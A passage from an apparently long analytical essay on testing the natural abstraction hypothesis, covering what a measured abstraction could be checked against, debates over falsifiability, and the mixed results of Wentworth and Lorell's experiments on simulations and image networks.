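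The translation guarantee still holds for the coin rows, but it covers only agents who have the probabilities exactly right. A network that never finds the hidden pattern falls short by only one bit per pair of rows, and the guarantee allows it to lack the latent entirely. A defender of the theory could reply that gears and trees don't hide their regularities like this. That may well be true, but then a prediction about a trained network needs a further condition that separates natural latents that gradient descent can find from those it can't.

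## What would a measured abstraction be checked against?

Suppose a method extracts a candidate for the abstraction "tree" from an image network. Testing the method requires comparing the candidate with the right answer. In natural abstraction theory, the right answer is a fact about the environment's true distribution, which for images means the probability of every possible picture. For example, whether a latent makes the two halves of a picture independent depends on the probabilities of all possible pairs of halves. Nobody knows these probabilities for photographs, or the corresponding ones for text.

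Collecting more photographs doesn't solve this. About 10^24,000 different grey pictures are possible at 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades per pixel, so a million different photographs almost certainly won't contain the same left half twice. If the tester treats the collection as the distribution, each left half occurs with only one right half. Even if the pictures were random noise, the halves would then share 19.9 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of a million), and the exact natural latent would be the picture's serial number. The serial number qualifies because either half identifies the picture and the number determines both halves.

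The tester therefore needs a substitute for the true distribution, such as human concepts, agreement between networks, or the distribution of a trained generative model.

### Human concepts

Human concepts are easy to use as a standard because people can label any photograph, but the hypothesis doesn't imply that every natural abstraction has a human name, or that every human concept is natural. AXRP's interview with Wentworth included a discussion of unnatural abstractions in humans. One commenter's example is the metre. Other cultures all had a concept of distance, but they measured it in cubits, yards or stadia.

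People can also lack a natural concept for a long time. A sceptic pointed out that nobody in 1600 had a correct formal concept of pressure, temperature or entropy, so people lacked them for 99.8% of the roughly 200,000 years our species has existed. If researchers in 1600 had found entropy inside a network, they would have reported a feature that matched no human concept.

Human judgement and the mathematical definition sometimes disagree about which concepts are natural. A reader asked how redundancy accounts for the number three when a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water are on the floor. You can't learn from any single object that there are three, yet few concepts seem more natural. A tester who trusts human concepts would count this against the definition, while one who trusts the definition would conclude that "three" isn't natural here.

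A human concept and a natural latent may contain different information even when they have the same name. Wentworth's example is the typical genome of a tree species. Given that genome and some background knowledge, the trees are roughly independent of one another, and you can work out the genome from any moderate-sized sample of trees. Biologists could tell that something like it existed long before they could sequence it. A network might likewise recognise the species without encoding any of the sequence. The tester has to decide whether having "the same abstraction" requires encoding the latent's value or only representing that the latent exists.

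### Agreement between networks

A tester who finds the same feature in ten separately trained networks can take this as a sign that the feature is natural, without having named it in advance. But networks usually have similar training data and designs. Margot Stakenborg argues in *an ontology of representations limits of universality* (2026) that these similarities explain the agreement researchers have found so far. People chose what to photograph and write about, and built cameras for the wavelengths human eyes can see. A network trained only on simulations of quantum systems or galaxies might learn quite different concepts.

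Stakenborg also suspects a selection effect, in which researchers notice the edge detectors in different image networks because they recognise them. Edge detectors are close to the best possible solution to a simple problem, so she finds their recurrence no more surprising than calculators giving the same value for pi. Other units respond to odd mixtures, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and the mixture varies from model to model.

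Supporters of convergence can reply that agreement should emerge once the training data cover everything. Stakenborg answers that even all the world's datasets would contain only what human instruments recorded. This is true, but by that standard no experiment could ever support the hypothesis, because any data researchers use will come from human instruments.

One commenter reported unreviewed experiments with evidence on both sides of whether networks converge on the same concepts. The commenter trained networks on which items occur close together in a sequence. One network reached 97% accuracy by memorising its training data, and nothing it learned transferred to new material, so convergence is not automatic. The same design, given too much text to memorise, reached only 42.75% but formed concepts that also applied to unfamiliar novels. Shuffling the order of the data removed 95% of the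 signal. The method also worked on gene-expression data, scoring 0.902 on a ranking score where guessing gets 0.5 and a standard similarity measure got 0.534. The commenter concluded that the order of events in the world constrains what networks learn. That may be right, but a method can work on both novels and genes without two networks having learned the same concept.

A more direct test would vary the data while keeping the scenes the same. For example, one network could learn from photographs of a set of streets and another from laser scans of the same streets. If both developed the same concepts, photographers' habits couldn't explain the match, although similar network designs still might.

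### A generative model's own distribution

An image generator defines a probability distribution, and the tester can draw as many pictures from it as she likes. She could treat this distribution as the truth and look for its natural latents, but they would reflect the generator's mistakes as well as the world.

Suppose everyone in real photographs wears matching earrings in one of sixteen equally common styles. The two earrings share 4 bits, and the style is an exact natural latent. Now suppose the generator picks the second earring at random half the time. The earrings it generates share only 1.2 bits, and each leaves 2.8 bits of uncertainty about the other. A constant now has a smaller error than the style of the left earring. The tester might conclude that earring style isn't a natural abstraction, when the flaw is in the generator. Much rarer mistakes can matter too, as with the network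 that gave a working channel a probability of 0.1% and ended up with a 1,000-bit latent.

The generator's distribution is the correct standard for the narrower question of whether the network's internal features match the natural latents of its own predictions, but a network trained on nonsense could also pass that test.

### What would count against the hypothesis?

Without an agreed right answer, supporters can explain away almost any mismatch. If a network's features match no human concept, they can say that the human concept was unnatural, that the network was too weak, or that the measurement was wrong. Any of these may be true in a given case.

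*Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay by a participant in an agent-foundations fellowship, considers which mismatches would refute the hypothesis. Supporters can attribute some mismatches to a system's sensors, environment or brain size. A system with a black-and-white camera has no concept of blue because the camera doesn't record color. An islander who has never seen a laptop has no concept of one because his environment contains none. A tarantula can't learn what Bulgaria is from lectures on Bulgarian history because its brain is too small.

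The essay also describes a game on a board of 36 black or white squares, in which a player moves a cursor and flips colours. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores for white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the middle. If both players' programs must be short, the first will probably use the concept of a top half and the second will probably use the concept of a rim, even though they see the same board through the same sensors. A player with plenty of memory needs neither concept, because it can store a separate rule for every square.

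If supporters excuse all these cases, the hypothesis covers only systems with similar sensors, environments, constraints and goals. The critic compares this to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", which says that systems agree if they are identical. In the discussion, the critic asked one supporter what would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

Another defender had already accepted only some of these excuses for a failure to converge. On this defender's account, systems need to interact with mostly the same environment but don't need similar sensors, although the more their sensors differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for instance, but came to use both concepts as their technology improved. The defender rejected different goals and constraints as an excuse, calling a failure to converge across them "one of the most canonical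 things which would falsify" the hypothesis. This test applies only if the goals and constraints reward fairly general abilities and the systems actually acquire them. Weaker systems may use only some of the natural abstractions, but those they use should come from a discrete set, not a continuous range.

This answer makes the hypothesis much easier to refute, but how easy depends on what counts as "general". The two board-game players are too narrow to qualify. If two powerful networks used different abstractions, someone could still argue that neither was general enough. To prevent this, the tester would have to set a standard of generality beforehand, and that standard couldn't depend on which abstractions a network uses.

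Another commenter suggested putting both players on the same board. The player who scores for the top half would then need the concept of a rim to predict the other's moves. This gives a definite prediction that the player should learn about the rim when the other is present, but has no reason to when playing alone. It also means that the natural abstractions depend on who else is in the environment.

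The supporter the critic had asked would count it as evidence against the hypothesis if different AI systems, described in terms of natural latents, didn't converge. They expected the hypothesis to hold only under certain assumptions, and didn't know how restrictive those were. Another commenter thought the counting numbers were enough to prove that natural abstractions exist, and on that reading no number of mismatches could refute the hypothesis.

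Alex Altair, who took part in the conversations behind the essay, proposed a version that could be made quantitative. In his version, small changes to a system's goals should change its abstractions only slightly, and a large change in abstractions should require exponentially different goals. Testing this would require a measure of distance between goals and another between sets of abstractions. The critic thought the idea promising but hadn't found any work on it.

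The phrase "most cognitive systems" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. One reader complained that whenever two systems fail to share an abstraction, a supporter can say the hypothesis is only about "most" systems. Suppose a tester trains twenty networks and twelve learn the concept. If "most" means nine in ten, the chance of a result this low is about 1 in 2,400. If it means more than half, twelve out of twenty is unremarkable. The tester can set the threshold for "most" in advance and list the network designs she samples from. But nobody can draw a random sample from all possible minds, so her result would apply only to those designs.

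### Waiting for the right definition

Jenner and colleagues called the lack of major experiments worrying. Wentworth replied that he already had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was easy to show to others. He was still working out the details, where it is hard to tell whether you are measuring the right thing.

He referred them to his essay *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, which opens with his time as a data scientist at a startup. The company was testing changes to its sign-up process, a few of which raised or lowered click-through rates by about 10%. While investigating an oddity in the daily figures, he found from log files that the server slowed down several times a day. A delay of 300 milliseconds reduced click-through by 30%, and delays of several seconds reduced it by more than 80%.

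A tester looking for abstractions could easily make this kind of mistake. A decoder that seems to find "tree" may be responding to the colour green, and one that finds nothing may have been applied to the wrong layer. A faulty definition can also spoil a test. Under the resampling definition, a finite network has no redundant information after endless resampling, so a result of zero would not have been evidence about trees. Wentworth was reasonable to be cautious while his definitions had problems like this.

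But he found the slow server by taking another measurement, which also let him say how much the delays mattered. In a discussion of the essay, a reader gave the example of a researcher making nanoparticles of uniform size. A single figure from a sizing instrument may convince her colleagues, but learning about the particles requires watching them under a microscope. Both examples support measuring many things early, even if no single measurement is decisive.

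If supporters use Wentworth's defence only against unwelcome results, counting matches as evidence and mismatches as bad measurements, no experiment can count against the theory. Wentworth did claim to have evidence for the rough version and thought it was too early to test the details, but other people can't weigh evidence they haven't seen. A tester can guard against using the defence selectively by naming the likely confusion in advance and checking for it. If she suspects that her decoder is responding to green, she can repeat the experiment with black-and-white photographs and accept the result either way.

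### Photographs or text?

The tester also has to choose a kind of network. Many interpretability researchers concentrate on language models. At the end of 2024 Wentworth called this a mistake, because he is interested in patterns in the physical world and text consists of symbols that already summarise it. If a language model links the words "human" and "dog", what this implies about actual people and dogs is complicated. A link between the human and dog parts of a picture shows more directly where dogs tend to be in relation to people.

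Several researchers disagreed with him. One considered images messy because every picture is a grid of colour values that depends on the camera angle as well as the scene. He or she thought text was cleaner, richer in meaning and closer to the concepts people use, since people think about chairs rather than arrangements of pixels. Another argued that the choice between images and text hardly affects the questions researchers can answer today, such as when networks learn to divide their work into modules, and that internet text is as entangled with the structure of the world as pictures are. A third had heard that more techniques work on larger and smarter language models, although a fourth weakly expected larger models to be harder to interpret.

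Wentworth replied that the step from pixels to "chair" is one of the main things researchers need to understand, and that people have already taken that step when they write text. His argument is stronger when the goal is to check whether an abstraction is natural. A language model may have the concept "tree" simply because people use the word, so a match with the human concept is weak evidence that the concept is natural. With a photograph, someone can at least measure the tree itself, although people still chose what to photograph. Text may be more useful for studying how a network encodes a concept once researchers know it is there.

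### Does the right answer depend on the observer?

Even complete knowledge of the world's probabilities might not determine the right abstraction, because different observers might need different summaries. Stakenborg argues that this happens even in thermodynamics. Boltzmann's entropy is the logarithm of the number of detailed states that fit a large-scale description. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so a physicist has to divide their possible values into cells to count the states. The classical laws of motion don't determine how to do this coarse-graining. The entropy of the exact probability distribution never changes, and only a coarse-grained entropy grows. An observer who chose a different coarse-graining might arrive at different large-scale variables.

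Some of this freedom is harmless. Halving the size of the cells in every direction adds six bits per molecule to the entropy of every large-scale state, three for position and three for velocity, so the differences in entropy between states stay the same. Which quantities we group states by matters more.

Wentworth had discussed a similar objection before Stakenborg's essay. A researcher asked him whether pressure would be natural for someone who cared only about the position of one particle. He said it would, by the same argument from chaos that applies to the box of gas. But he agreed that observers with different senses could have different natural abstractions.

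Wentworth expected such differences to matter less for generally intelligent systems. A player who learns only near the end how to win a game benefits from gathering information and building general-purpose tools early on. Similarly, people have built cameras that detect heat they can't see. The other researcher found this plausible but wanted more quantitative arguments.

A rough calculation for a gas supports Wentworth. Suppose each collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty by ten. Instruments a billion times more precise would then extend the forecast by only nine collisions. A molecule in air collides several billion times a second, so the advantage lasts a few billionths of a second. Observers with very different instruments will therefore use the same summary for any longer forecast. A test still has to specify the precision and the length of the forecast, and nobody has done a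 comparable calculation for trees.

### Environments with known answers

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by creating the data themselves, as some have in experiments on how networks represent beliefs. Suppose a program generates pictures made of sixteen patches. It gives all the patches in a picture the same hidden tint, puts a random symbol in one of them, and adds noise. The tint is a natural latent because every patch reveals it and it accounts for what the patches have in common, while the symbol isn't one because the other fifteen patches don't reveal it.

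The tester can first apply her method to the program's known probabilities, without any network. If the method finds the tint and ignores the symbol, she can apply it to networks of several designs that have learned to fill in missing patches. If it fails to find the tint in them, the first check makes it less likely that the method is at fault. If it succeeds, she will know that these networks learn a natural latent when the data contain one. But she put the tint in the data herself, so the result wouldn't show that the physical world contains natural latents, or that "tree" is one of them.

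Simulated physics is closer to the real world. In a simulation of colliding discs, conservation of energy follows from the collision rules, so nobody has to add it. The tester can also check a proposed summary without knowing the correct one. She starts many runs that share the same summary but differ in everything else, then tests whether the other starting details still help predict the outcome much later. If the summary omits the size of the box, runs with the same energy will spread over different areas, and box size will predict how far the discs spread. She has to choose the range of starting states, the precision of the measurements and how long to wait before predicting the outcome, but she can publish all three choices before she trains a network. If capable networks then failed to agree on a summary that had passed this check, supporters could still argue that the simulation was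 too simple to represent the natural world.

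## What happened when the theory was tried on networks and simulations?

Wentworth planned to start with simulated systems. He hoped to have efficient algorithms for computing their natural abstractions by mid-2022, but at the end of that year he wrote that this "basically didn't happen". The table lists the programme's known attempts to apply the theory.

| Period | System | Goal | Result | What became public |
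|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Game of Life | Compute its natural abstractions | Failed | One line |
| 2022 | Small network that generates MNIST digits | Compute "local" abstractions | Worked "quite well" | One line and a later comment |
| Late 2023 to early 2024 | Standard image generator | Edit pictures through natural latents | Worked badly | A few paragraphs |
| 2024 | 24 noisy measurements of one number | Compute a natural latent from the probabilities | Matched the known latent | Method, numbers and code |
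| 2024 | Fluids | Find summaries for faster simulation | Nothing notable | One paragraph |
| Late 2024 | Another image generator | Not stated | Unknown | An announcement |

### Gliders and digits

The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. People who watch the game agree on many of its objects. The best known is the glider, a group of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps.

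Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in this game and failed. When Wentworth mentioned the attempt, a reader asked which abstractions they were looking for and how the calculation failed. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the definition picked out the wrong things or the calculation never finished.

Whether a test finds the glider depends heavily on how the test is set up. The glider leaves any given cell within a few steps, so a tester who treats single cells as the variables will find little trace of it. If the variables are whole boards at different times, the glider can be identified from every board until it hits something. The tester also has to choose how likely each starting board is, because mediation and redundancy are properties of probability distributions. If every run starts with one glider at a random place on an empty board,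 only its position is uncertain, and any method will find it. If the cells start at random, gliders are a small part of the pattern and most of the rest is debris.

The other 2022 experiment used a small network that generates MNIST digits. Wentworth wrote only that he had calculated abstractions that were local "in a certain sense". Two years later, a reader asked how this success fitted with the failure of the image editor. Wentworth answered that the two had gone about equally well, but he had judged them by different standards. With the digits, he had been satisfied if anything in the picture moved in any natural way, while the editor was supposed to do things like move one person's head.

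The higher standard was reasonable for a product, but neither standard was quantitative. A tester could get a number by showing people pairs of edited digits, with one edit following the theory and the other changing the activations in a direction chosen without it, such as the one in which they vary most. If people preferred the theory's edit in 70 of 100 pairs, luck would be an unlikely explanation, since 100 flips of a fair coin give at least 70 heads only about once in 25,000 tries. The comparison is needed because edits unrelated to natural latents can also produce natural-looking changes.

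At the end of 2022, Wentworth planned to implement the algorithms implied by the exponential-family formula, but his proof failed within a few months, leaving the algorithms without justification.

### A calculation with published numbers

Wentworth and Lorell later devised a way to compute a natural latent without guessing it first. They redraw each variable once, given the original values of all the others, and use the complete set of redrawn values, X′, as the latent. This replaces the noise specific to each variable but should preserve the information the variables share. The 2022 resampling definition instead repeats the redrawing indefinitely.

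They tried the method on their test system of 24 noisy measurements of a number θ. All its variables are normally distributed, so a computer can calculate all the errors from their covariances.

| Error, in bits | θ | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0 | 0.001 |
| Redundancy, if any one measurement should be enough | 2.139 | 2.131 |
| Redundancy, if any 23 should be enough | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

The redrawn values do about as well as θ, although the procedure never uses θ. Wentworth and Lorell also had a theorem that limits how much better any other latent could be. For this system, nine times the mediation error plus seven times the redundancy error must be at least 2.13 bits, so a latent with perfect mediation must have a redundancy error of at least 0.30 bits. The theorem doesn't settle whether a better latent exists between that limit and θ's 2.14 bits.

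This attempt comes closest to a quantitative test, but it tests the algebra on a distribution that Wentworth and Lorell wrote down themselves. Repeating it on a trained network requires the probability of each variable given all the others, which a covariance table does not give. The result would also be hard to use because X′ contains as many numbers as the original data. For a photograph, X′ would be a second photograph with every patch redrawn, and someone would still have to work out what the two have in common.

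### The image editor

Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 building an image editor on top of a standard image generator. They wanted to find natural latents inside the network and let users change them. For example, the position of a head is a plausible natural latent for the parts of a face, because an eye, an ear and a chin each show roughly where the head is. Other people had built editors that change a generator's internal variables, but Wentworth hoped natural latents would match human concepts better, so that an edit would feel like moving an object in the scene. He also hoped users' reactions would help improve the theory.

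The editor's makers planned to use the easiest and crudest method at each step. They hoped this would be enough, and expected to learn something from the failure if it wasn't. The editor worked badly, and they learned little from it. Wentworth's account includes no mediation or redundancy errors for the latents and no score for the edits.

A bad edit is hard to interpret because it has many possible causes. The theory may be wrong about which concepts are natural, or it may be right but the approximation used to find the latents may be poor. This generator may not represent heads separately from bodies, or the editor may have changed the wrong layer. Any one of the shortcuts could also have spoiled the result.

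Such a failure can barely change your confidence in the theory, as some invented probabilities show. Suppose you are 80% confident in the theory, and the editor also needs a good approximation, a suitable network and harmless shortcuts, each with a 50% chance. The editor then has a 10% chance of working. If it fails, your confidence in the theory should fall from 80% to 78%. If each of the other three conditions had a 95% chance of being met, the same failure would reduce your confidence to 36%.

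Two controls would have raised those chances or shown where the trouble was. Wentworth and Lorell could have marked the heads in some generated pictures by hand, trained a simple decoder to find their position in the activations, and edited along the decoder's direction. If those edits had also failed, the network or the editing method would have been a likely cause. They could also have estimated each latent's errors before changing it. Large errors would have suggested a problem with the search for latents. If the errors were small but the edited pictures still came out strange, that would have suggested that the latents were natural by the definition but weren't human concepts, or that the editor was changing them in the wrong place.

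Moving a head is also difficult because the hair and collar have to fit the new position, and the editor has to fill in the wall that was behind the head. John Wentworth's 2025 update lists a general version of this problem as unsolved. Generating the details of a small region from a summary requires a realistic boundary for the region, and he and Lorell don't know how to generate that either. This may not be what went wrong, since a generator can often fill in such details by itself. But a smeared collar would have looked like a failure of the latent even if the latent was right.

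### Fluids and a second generator

In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. Engineers who simulate a fluid at several scales usually decide which summaries to pass from the fine scale to the coarse one and program each level by hand. Wentworth hoped the theory could find the summaries automatically. By the end of the year, the project had produced nothing notable.

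Fluids offer a clearer standard than pictures of people, because a tester can compare a coarse simulation with a fine one of the same flow. In three dimensions, making the cells ten times as wide reduces their number by a factor of a thousand. The time steps can usually be ten times as long too, so the coarse simulation needs about 10,000 times less computation. If the theory's summaries predicted the drag on a wing more accurately than an engineer's summaries did with the same amount of computation, that would show that natural latents are useful summaries of a physical system, though not that networks learn them.

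At the end of 2024 the pair were working on another image-generator project, and Wentworth said they might write more about it later. His 2025 update doesn't mention the project, and a web search found no separate account of it, so its outcome is unknown. In the update he writes that they continued to publish some work on natural latents but that their "main focus has shifted" to finding the next piece of the theory.

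Wentworth had also proposed a more direct comparison of networks. *The Pragmascope Idea* describes an instrument that takes in a system and returns its natural summaries. He didn't yet know what form the summaries should take, and expected to avoid the question in the first experiments by translating one network's internal concepts into another's. The two networks would have different architectures but learn from the same data, and both would have to be able to fit that data perfectly and do well on new data. Such a test could give evidence for universality before anyone has settled on a definition of a natural abstraction. It wasn't one of the two experiments he reported at the end of 2022.

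### The MNIST test in detail

Jenner, Lang and Chan's 2023 proposal for handwritten digits is more detailed than the programme's account of any of its network experiments. It tests the definitions Wentworth used before natural latents, and has these steps.

1. Train a model that gives the probability p(X) of any image X of 28 by 28 pixels. The critics suggested a normalising flow, a reversible network that turns random noise into images and can therefore calculate exact probabilities. Once its images look realistic, leave it unchanged.
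2. Choose an adjustable function Λ(X), and begin with one that simply copies the image. The pixels are then independent given Λ, because Λ already specifies all of them.
3. Adjust Λ to reduce its entropy while keeping the pixels nearly independent of one another given Λ.
4. Run many images through the finished function and see whether the outputs cluster by digit and writing style.

With a weight β on the independence requirement, the quantity to minimise in the third step is

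H(Λ(X)) + β · Σ I(Xᵢ; X≠ᵢ | Λ(X)),

where X≠ᵢ stands for all the pixels except Xᵢ. The sum has 784 penalty terms, one per pixel, and each measures what the other 783 pixels still reveal about that pixel once Λ is known.

If you uncover a picture of a six bit by bit, you can soon guess the rest, but if you already know it's a six, seeing one half tells you much less about the other. This is the reason for hoping that Λ would capture the digit. One half still shows how thick the pen was and how far the writing slants, so the critics expected Λ to keep some style as well. They also suggested a control in which every image shows the same digit, in which case Λ should keep only the style.

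This control could be used to make a quantitative prediction, though the critics didn't make one. Knowing which of ten equally common digits an image shows provides about 3.3 bits of information. If Λ consists of digit and style, its entropy for the full set should therefore be about 3.3 bits higher than its average entropy in ten runs on one digit each. A Λ that copied the whole image would show the same difference, so the test would also need a limit on the total entropy.

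The critics seriously doubted that the experiment would work. Each penalty term involves the other 783 pixels, which would have about 10^236 combinations even if every pixel were black or white, so no one can calculate a term by listing them. The critics suggested replacing the 784 terms with a single measure of dependence among all the pixels, if a good approximation could be found. They also worried that the trained model might give high probability to images that don't look like digits, in which case Λ would summarise the model's mistakes. And a low-entropy Λ might still not be minimal in Wentworth's sense, which requires every other latent that makes the pixels independent to contain it. Checking this would require training other latents for comparison, and the critics saw no principled way to decide how many would be enough.

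The weight β also strongly affects what Λ records. Suppose all 784 pixels share one bit of information. If Λ omits it, the bit adds to all 784 penalty terms, whereas recording it adds only one bit to the entropy. A bit shared by just two neighbouring pixels adds to two terms. With β at 1, both bits are worth recording, but with β at 0.1, only bits shared by more than ten pixels are. If the independence requirement is strict, Λ must keep every bit that two neighbours share, and it may consist mostly of details about the edges of pen strokes. Choosing β therefore means deciding, once again, how many parts must share a fact before it counts as an abstraction.

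A companion experiment would redraw a digit pixel by pixel many times. The critics hoped the result would be an idealised digit with the same value and style, matching what Λ contains. But with enough redrawing a four can turn into a nine, and in the short run the digit may stay the same only because neighbouring pixels nearly determine one another.

### Has anyone else measured it?

One search of arXiv found no study that computes mediation or redundancy errors, or looks for natural latents, in a trained network. The search could have missed work that uses other terms, including a run of something like the MNIST test.

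A survey of AI safety research estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full time on natural abstractions, and lists eight outputs. One is Wentworth and Lorell's paper on natural latents, and several others present different theories of concepts or of how levels of description relate. None of the eight titles mentions a test of natural latents on a trained network.

*Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) makes a claim close to one of the definition's two conditions, redundancy. It argues that natural data are redundant in what they reveal about a task as well as in the raw input. If several separate parts of an input each reveal the answer, the answer nearly satisfies this condition, but it may still fail the mediation condition. For example, the left and right halves of a photograph of a dog share the lighting, the breed and the background,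 so they remain strongly dependent even once you know that the photograph shows a dog.

Outsiders could already attempt a crude version of the full test, since Wentworth and Lorell state both conditions for any list of observed variables. A tester could take activations from two distant parts of an image network, sort each set into sixteen clusters, and use a ten-way label as the latent. That gives 2,560 combinations of two clusters and a label, few enough that with 100,000 pictures the standard estimate of the mediation error would be only about 0.02 bits too high on average.

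Clustering discards information, so it can hide dependence between the two parts but can't create it. A large mediation error between the clusters is therefore evidence against the label, but a small one may only mean that the clusters are too coarse. For redundancy, if the clusters identify the label, the full activations do too, but the full activations may identify it even when the clusters don't.

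Decoders already provide much of the redundancy measurement. A decoder's average log loss on fresh pictures, in bits, can't be lower than the uncertainty about the label that remains given the activations, apart from sampling error. If two decoders that use activations from distant parts of the network each have a loss of 0.2 bits, both deterministic redundancy errors are at most 0.2 bits. Such a study would still need to measure the mediation error and include a comparison against a constant and a copy of one set of clusters.

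## How do the researchers explain the slow progress?

Wentworth's posts make it easy to compare his expectations with what happened. He announced the test project on 6 April 2021, in the first *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* post, and reported on it that September. In December 2021 he published a plan for AI alignment that depended heavily on the theory, and he has updated the plan around the end of every year since.

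| Date | What Wentworth expected or needed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | At least six months' work on algorithms, then networks trained on simulated systems | The linear method failed, and the experiments couldn't start |
| September 2021 | "Very close" to a program that takes in a simulation and returns its natural abstractions | No such program by the end of 2022 |
| December 2021 | Efficient algorithms by mid-2022, the core concepts in about three years and working methods in about five more | The algorithms "basically didn't happen" |
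| December 2022 | Algorithms derived from the exponential-family formula | The proof of the formula failed within months |
| December 2023 | A simple product, if the work on an image generator succeeded | The image editor worked badly |
| End of 2024 | Three to four times the current productivity | The main focus moved to finding the theory's "next foothold" |
| End of 2025 | The next foothold, with no date | Still open when he wrote |

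The three-year and five-year figures come from the 2022 update, in which John Wentworth said he had privately expected the whole plan to take about eight years. He expected the two stages to overlap, with more of the theory near the start. On that schedule, he should have had the core concepts by the end of 2024. A year later, he wrote that one could reasonably call natural latents the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, and that he and Lorell didn't yet know what the next foothold would look like. The theoretical stage was therefore at least a year late, and most of the practical stage remained to be done.

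### Was the theory ahead of schedule?

At the end of 2022, Wentworth thought his theoretical work had gone "considerably faster than expected", while crossing the theory-practice gap, his name for the distance between a theorem and a working method, had gone "mildly slower". He noted that this combination can mean a theory is becoming disconnected from reality, but the difference was too small to worry him yet.

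He gave some ordinary reasons for the delay. In the first half of 2022 he had accepted nearly every invitation to a conference or workshop, which he later considered a mistake. He had also trained newcomers to the field and written up introductory arguments that nobody else had set out properly.

These commitments can't explain much of the shortage of experiments, because experiments took up little of Wentworth's time. He estimated that he could run one and explore the results in a few days, or a couple of weeks at most, while each round of theory took far longer. After the two experiments of 2022, he had the results he needed for the moment and was again waiting for better theory, so he would presumably have spent most of any extra time on theory.

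He also believed the theory was ahead partly because he twice overestimated how finished it was. The 2022 update reported a "satisfying proof" of the exponential-family formula, which he gave up within a few months. Two years later he wrote that natural latents had "basically solved" the theory's problem with approximation, so it was time to work on the theory-practice gap. But six months earlier, the million-bit channel example had shown that two agents' natural latents can differ enormously even if their probabilities differ only slightly by the usual measure.

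The dates therefore support Wentworth's view that theory was the bottleneck but contradict his view that it was ahead. The 2022 formula was unproven, so anyone who had applied it to a network could have learned little about natural abstractions from a failure.

John Wentworth never expected crossing the gap between theory and practice to be easy. In his original plan, he predicted that most of the work of understanding would go into crossing it, and wrote that "if the theory doesn't work in practice, then we're still confused". In the discussion of the 2024 update, a reader quoted the warning from two years earlier and asked how the difficulty had compared with his expectations since then. Wentworth answered that it had been "pretty on-par".

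The 2024 update estimated that Wentworth and Lorell needed to become three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. Wentworth thought that working with Lorell had already tripled his own output, so the target was about nine to twelve times what he could do alone. If "on track" refers to the eight-year schedule, the five years of work remaining at the end of 2024 would have taken 15 to 20 years at their actual pace.

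Wentworth hoped that much of the increase would come from an "empirical feedback engine", in which users' reactions to a product would show where the theory was wrong. At the end of 2024 this wasn't really running yet. The pair needed feedback to speed up the theory, but needed better theory to build something that would give useful feedback.

Wentworth had also counted on help from others. In 2022 he gave a 40% chance that, within a year or two, most alignment researchers would be studying the internal language of neural networks, while theorists worked out which mathematical structures to look for. By the end of 2024 he had largely given up hope that the field would soon agree on its basic questions and methods. He lowered his estimate of a good outcome from AI to below 50% and assumed that he and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves.

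### Why put theory first?

Wentworth originally planned to alternate quickly between engineering, experiments and theory, rather than spend years on theory before running experiments. In the September 2021 report, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he called this "the fast way to make progress". When chaos made his linear approximations fail, he went back to what he called "glacially slow theorizing". He only later developed a general case for theory.

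John Wentworth's main argument is that engineering works best where people already understand the foundations. Mechanical engineers have Newton's laws, and electrical engineers have Maxwell's equations. They can test a steel bar or a circuit component on its own, calculate how many of them will behave together, and often get a new bridge or circuit right the first time. Without such a theory, engineers have far too many designs to try. In the version of his plan published on 30 December 2023, Wentworth imagined engineers in 1600 who want a mile-high tower as soon as possible. He argued that they should study materials and the behaviour of structures, and build the tower only near the end, instead of building a series of ever taller towers.

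This is a good argument against trying to build a finished alignment method immediately, but the engineers in the story would still make many measurements. Wentworth mentions that Galileo miscalculated the breaking strength of a beam. Galileo's rule gives a rectangular beam three times the strength that the modern formula does, and anyone could have found the discrepancy by pulling on a wooden rod until it snapped, then loading a similar one from the side. The equivalent test for natural abstractions would be to train a small network on data with a known latent, which doesn't require a finished alignment method.

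There are also historical counterexamples. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics in 1824. He developed his theory by thinking about engines.

Wentworth has another reason to doubt that experiments can replace theory. He thinks they mostly show that a definition is wrong, without showing how to fix it. For example, in an earlier test he tried to find an agent's model of the world by searching a physical system for a matching mathematical structure. He chose a very simple structure called naive Bayes, in which one hidden cause produces several clues that are otherwise independent. The search reduced to solving linear equations, so he could try it on a published set of equations for how *E. coli* bacteria steer towards food. The solution was extremely unstable, so tiny changes in the numbers would produce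 completely different answers. He concluded that his definition was missing some constraints.

The *E. coli* test supports his point, since he couldn't tell from the unstable numbers which constraints to add. He later proposed a candidate, that the variables in an agent's model should correspond to things in its surroundings. But the test also shows how useful a quick measurement can be. It ruled out a definition that had looked reasonable on paper and showed him what kind of thing was missing. He learned much less from three to four months on the image editor, because its failure had so many possible causes.

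Wentworth also worried that findings on today's networks won't apply to later ones. In the 2024 discussion, a reader was concerned that most of the difficulty would lie in getting good results on deep learning, and that more theorems about other systems wouldn't help much. Wentworth said he tended to worry about the opposite problem. His example was the change from an ordinary language model to a much larger reasoning model that in effect simulates a society of people talking to each other. A researcher's understanding of how the first model produces each word might even hold for the second, but the words would relate very differently to what the system does in the world.

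This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to make future AI systems safe. It is a weaker reason to postpone testing the natural abstraction hypothesis, which claims that very different minds learn the same concepts. If image networks of several designs encoded a concept this year and their successors didn't, that change would be evidence about the hypothesis. The worry also doesn't explain the timing, because Wentworth experimented on image networks in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

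### Finding the truth or defending it?

In 2023, two years after the project was announced, Jenner, Lang and Chan weren't sure that it was much closer to a major experiment. Meanwhile, researchers who had started by studying the networks themselves were already making progress on whether different networks learn similar concepts. The critics therefore doubted that Wentworth's theory was a good way to settle the universality hypothesis, though they agreed that the question was important.

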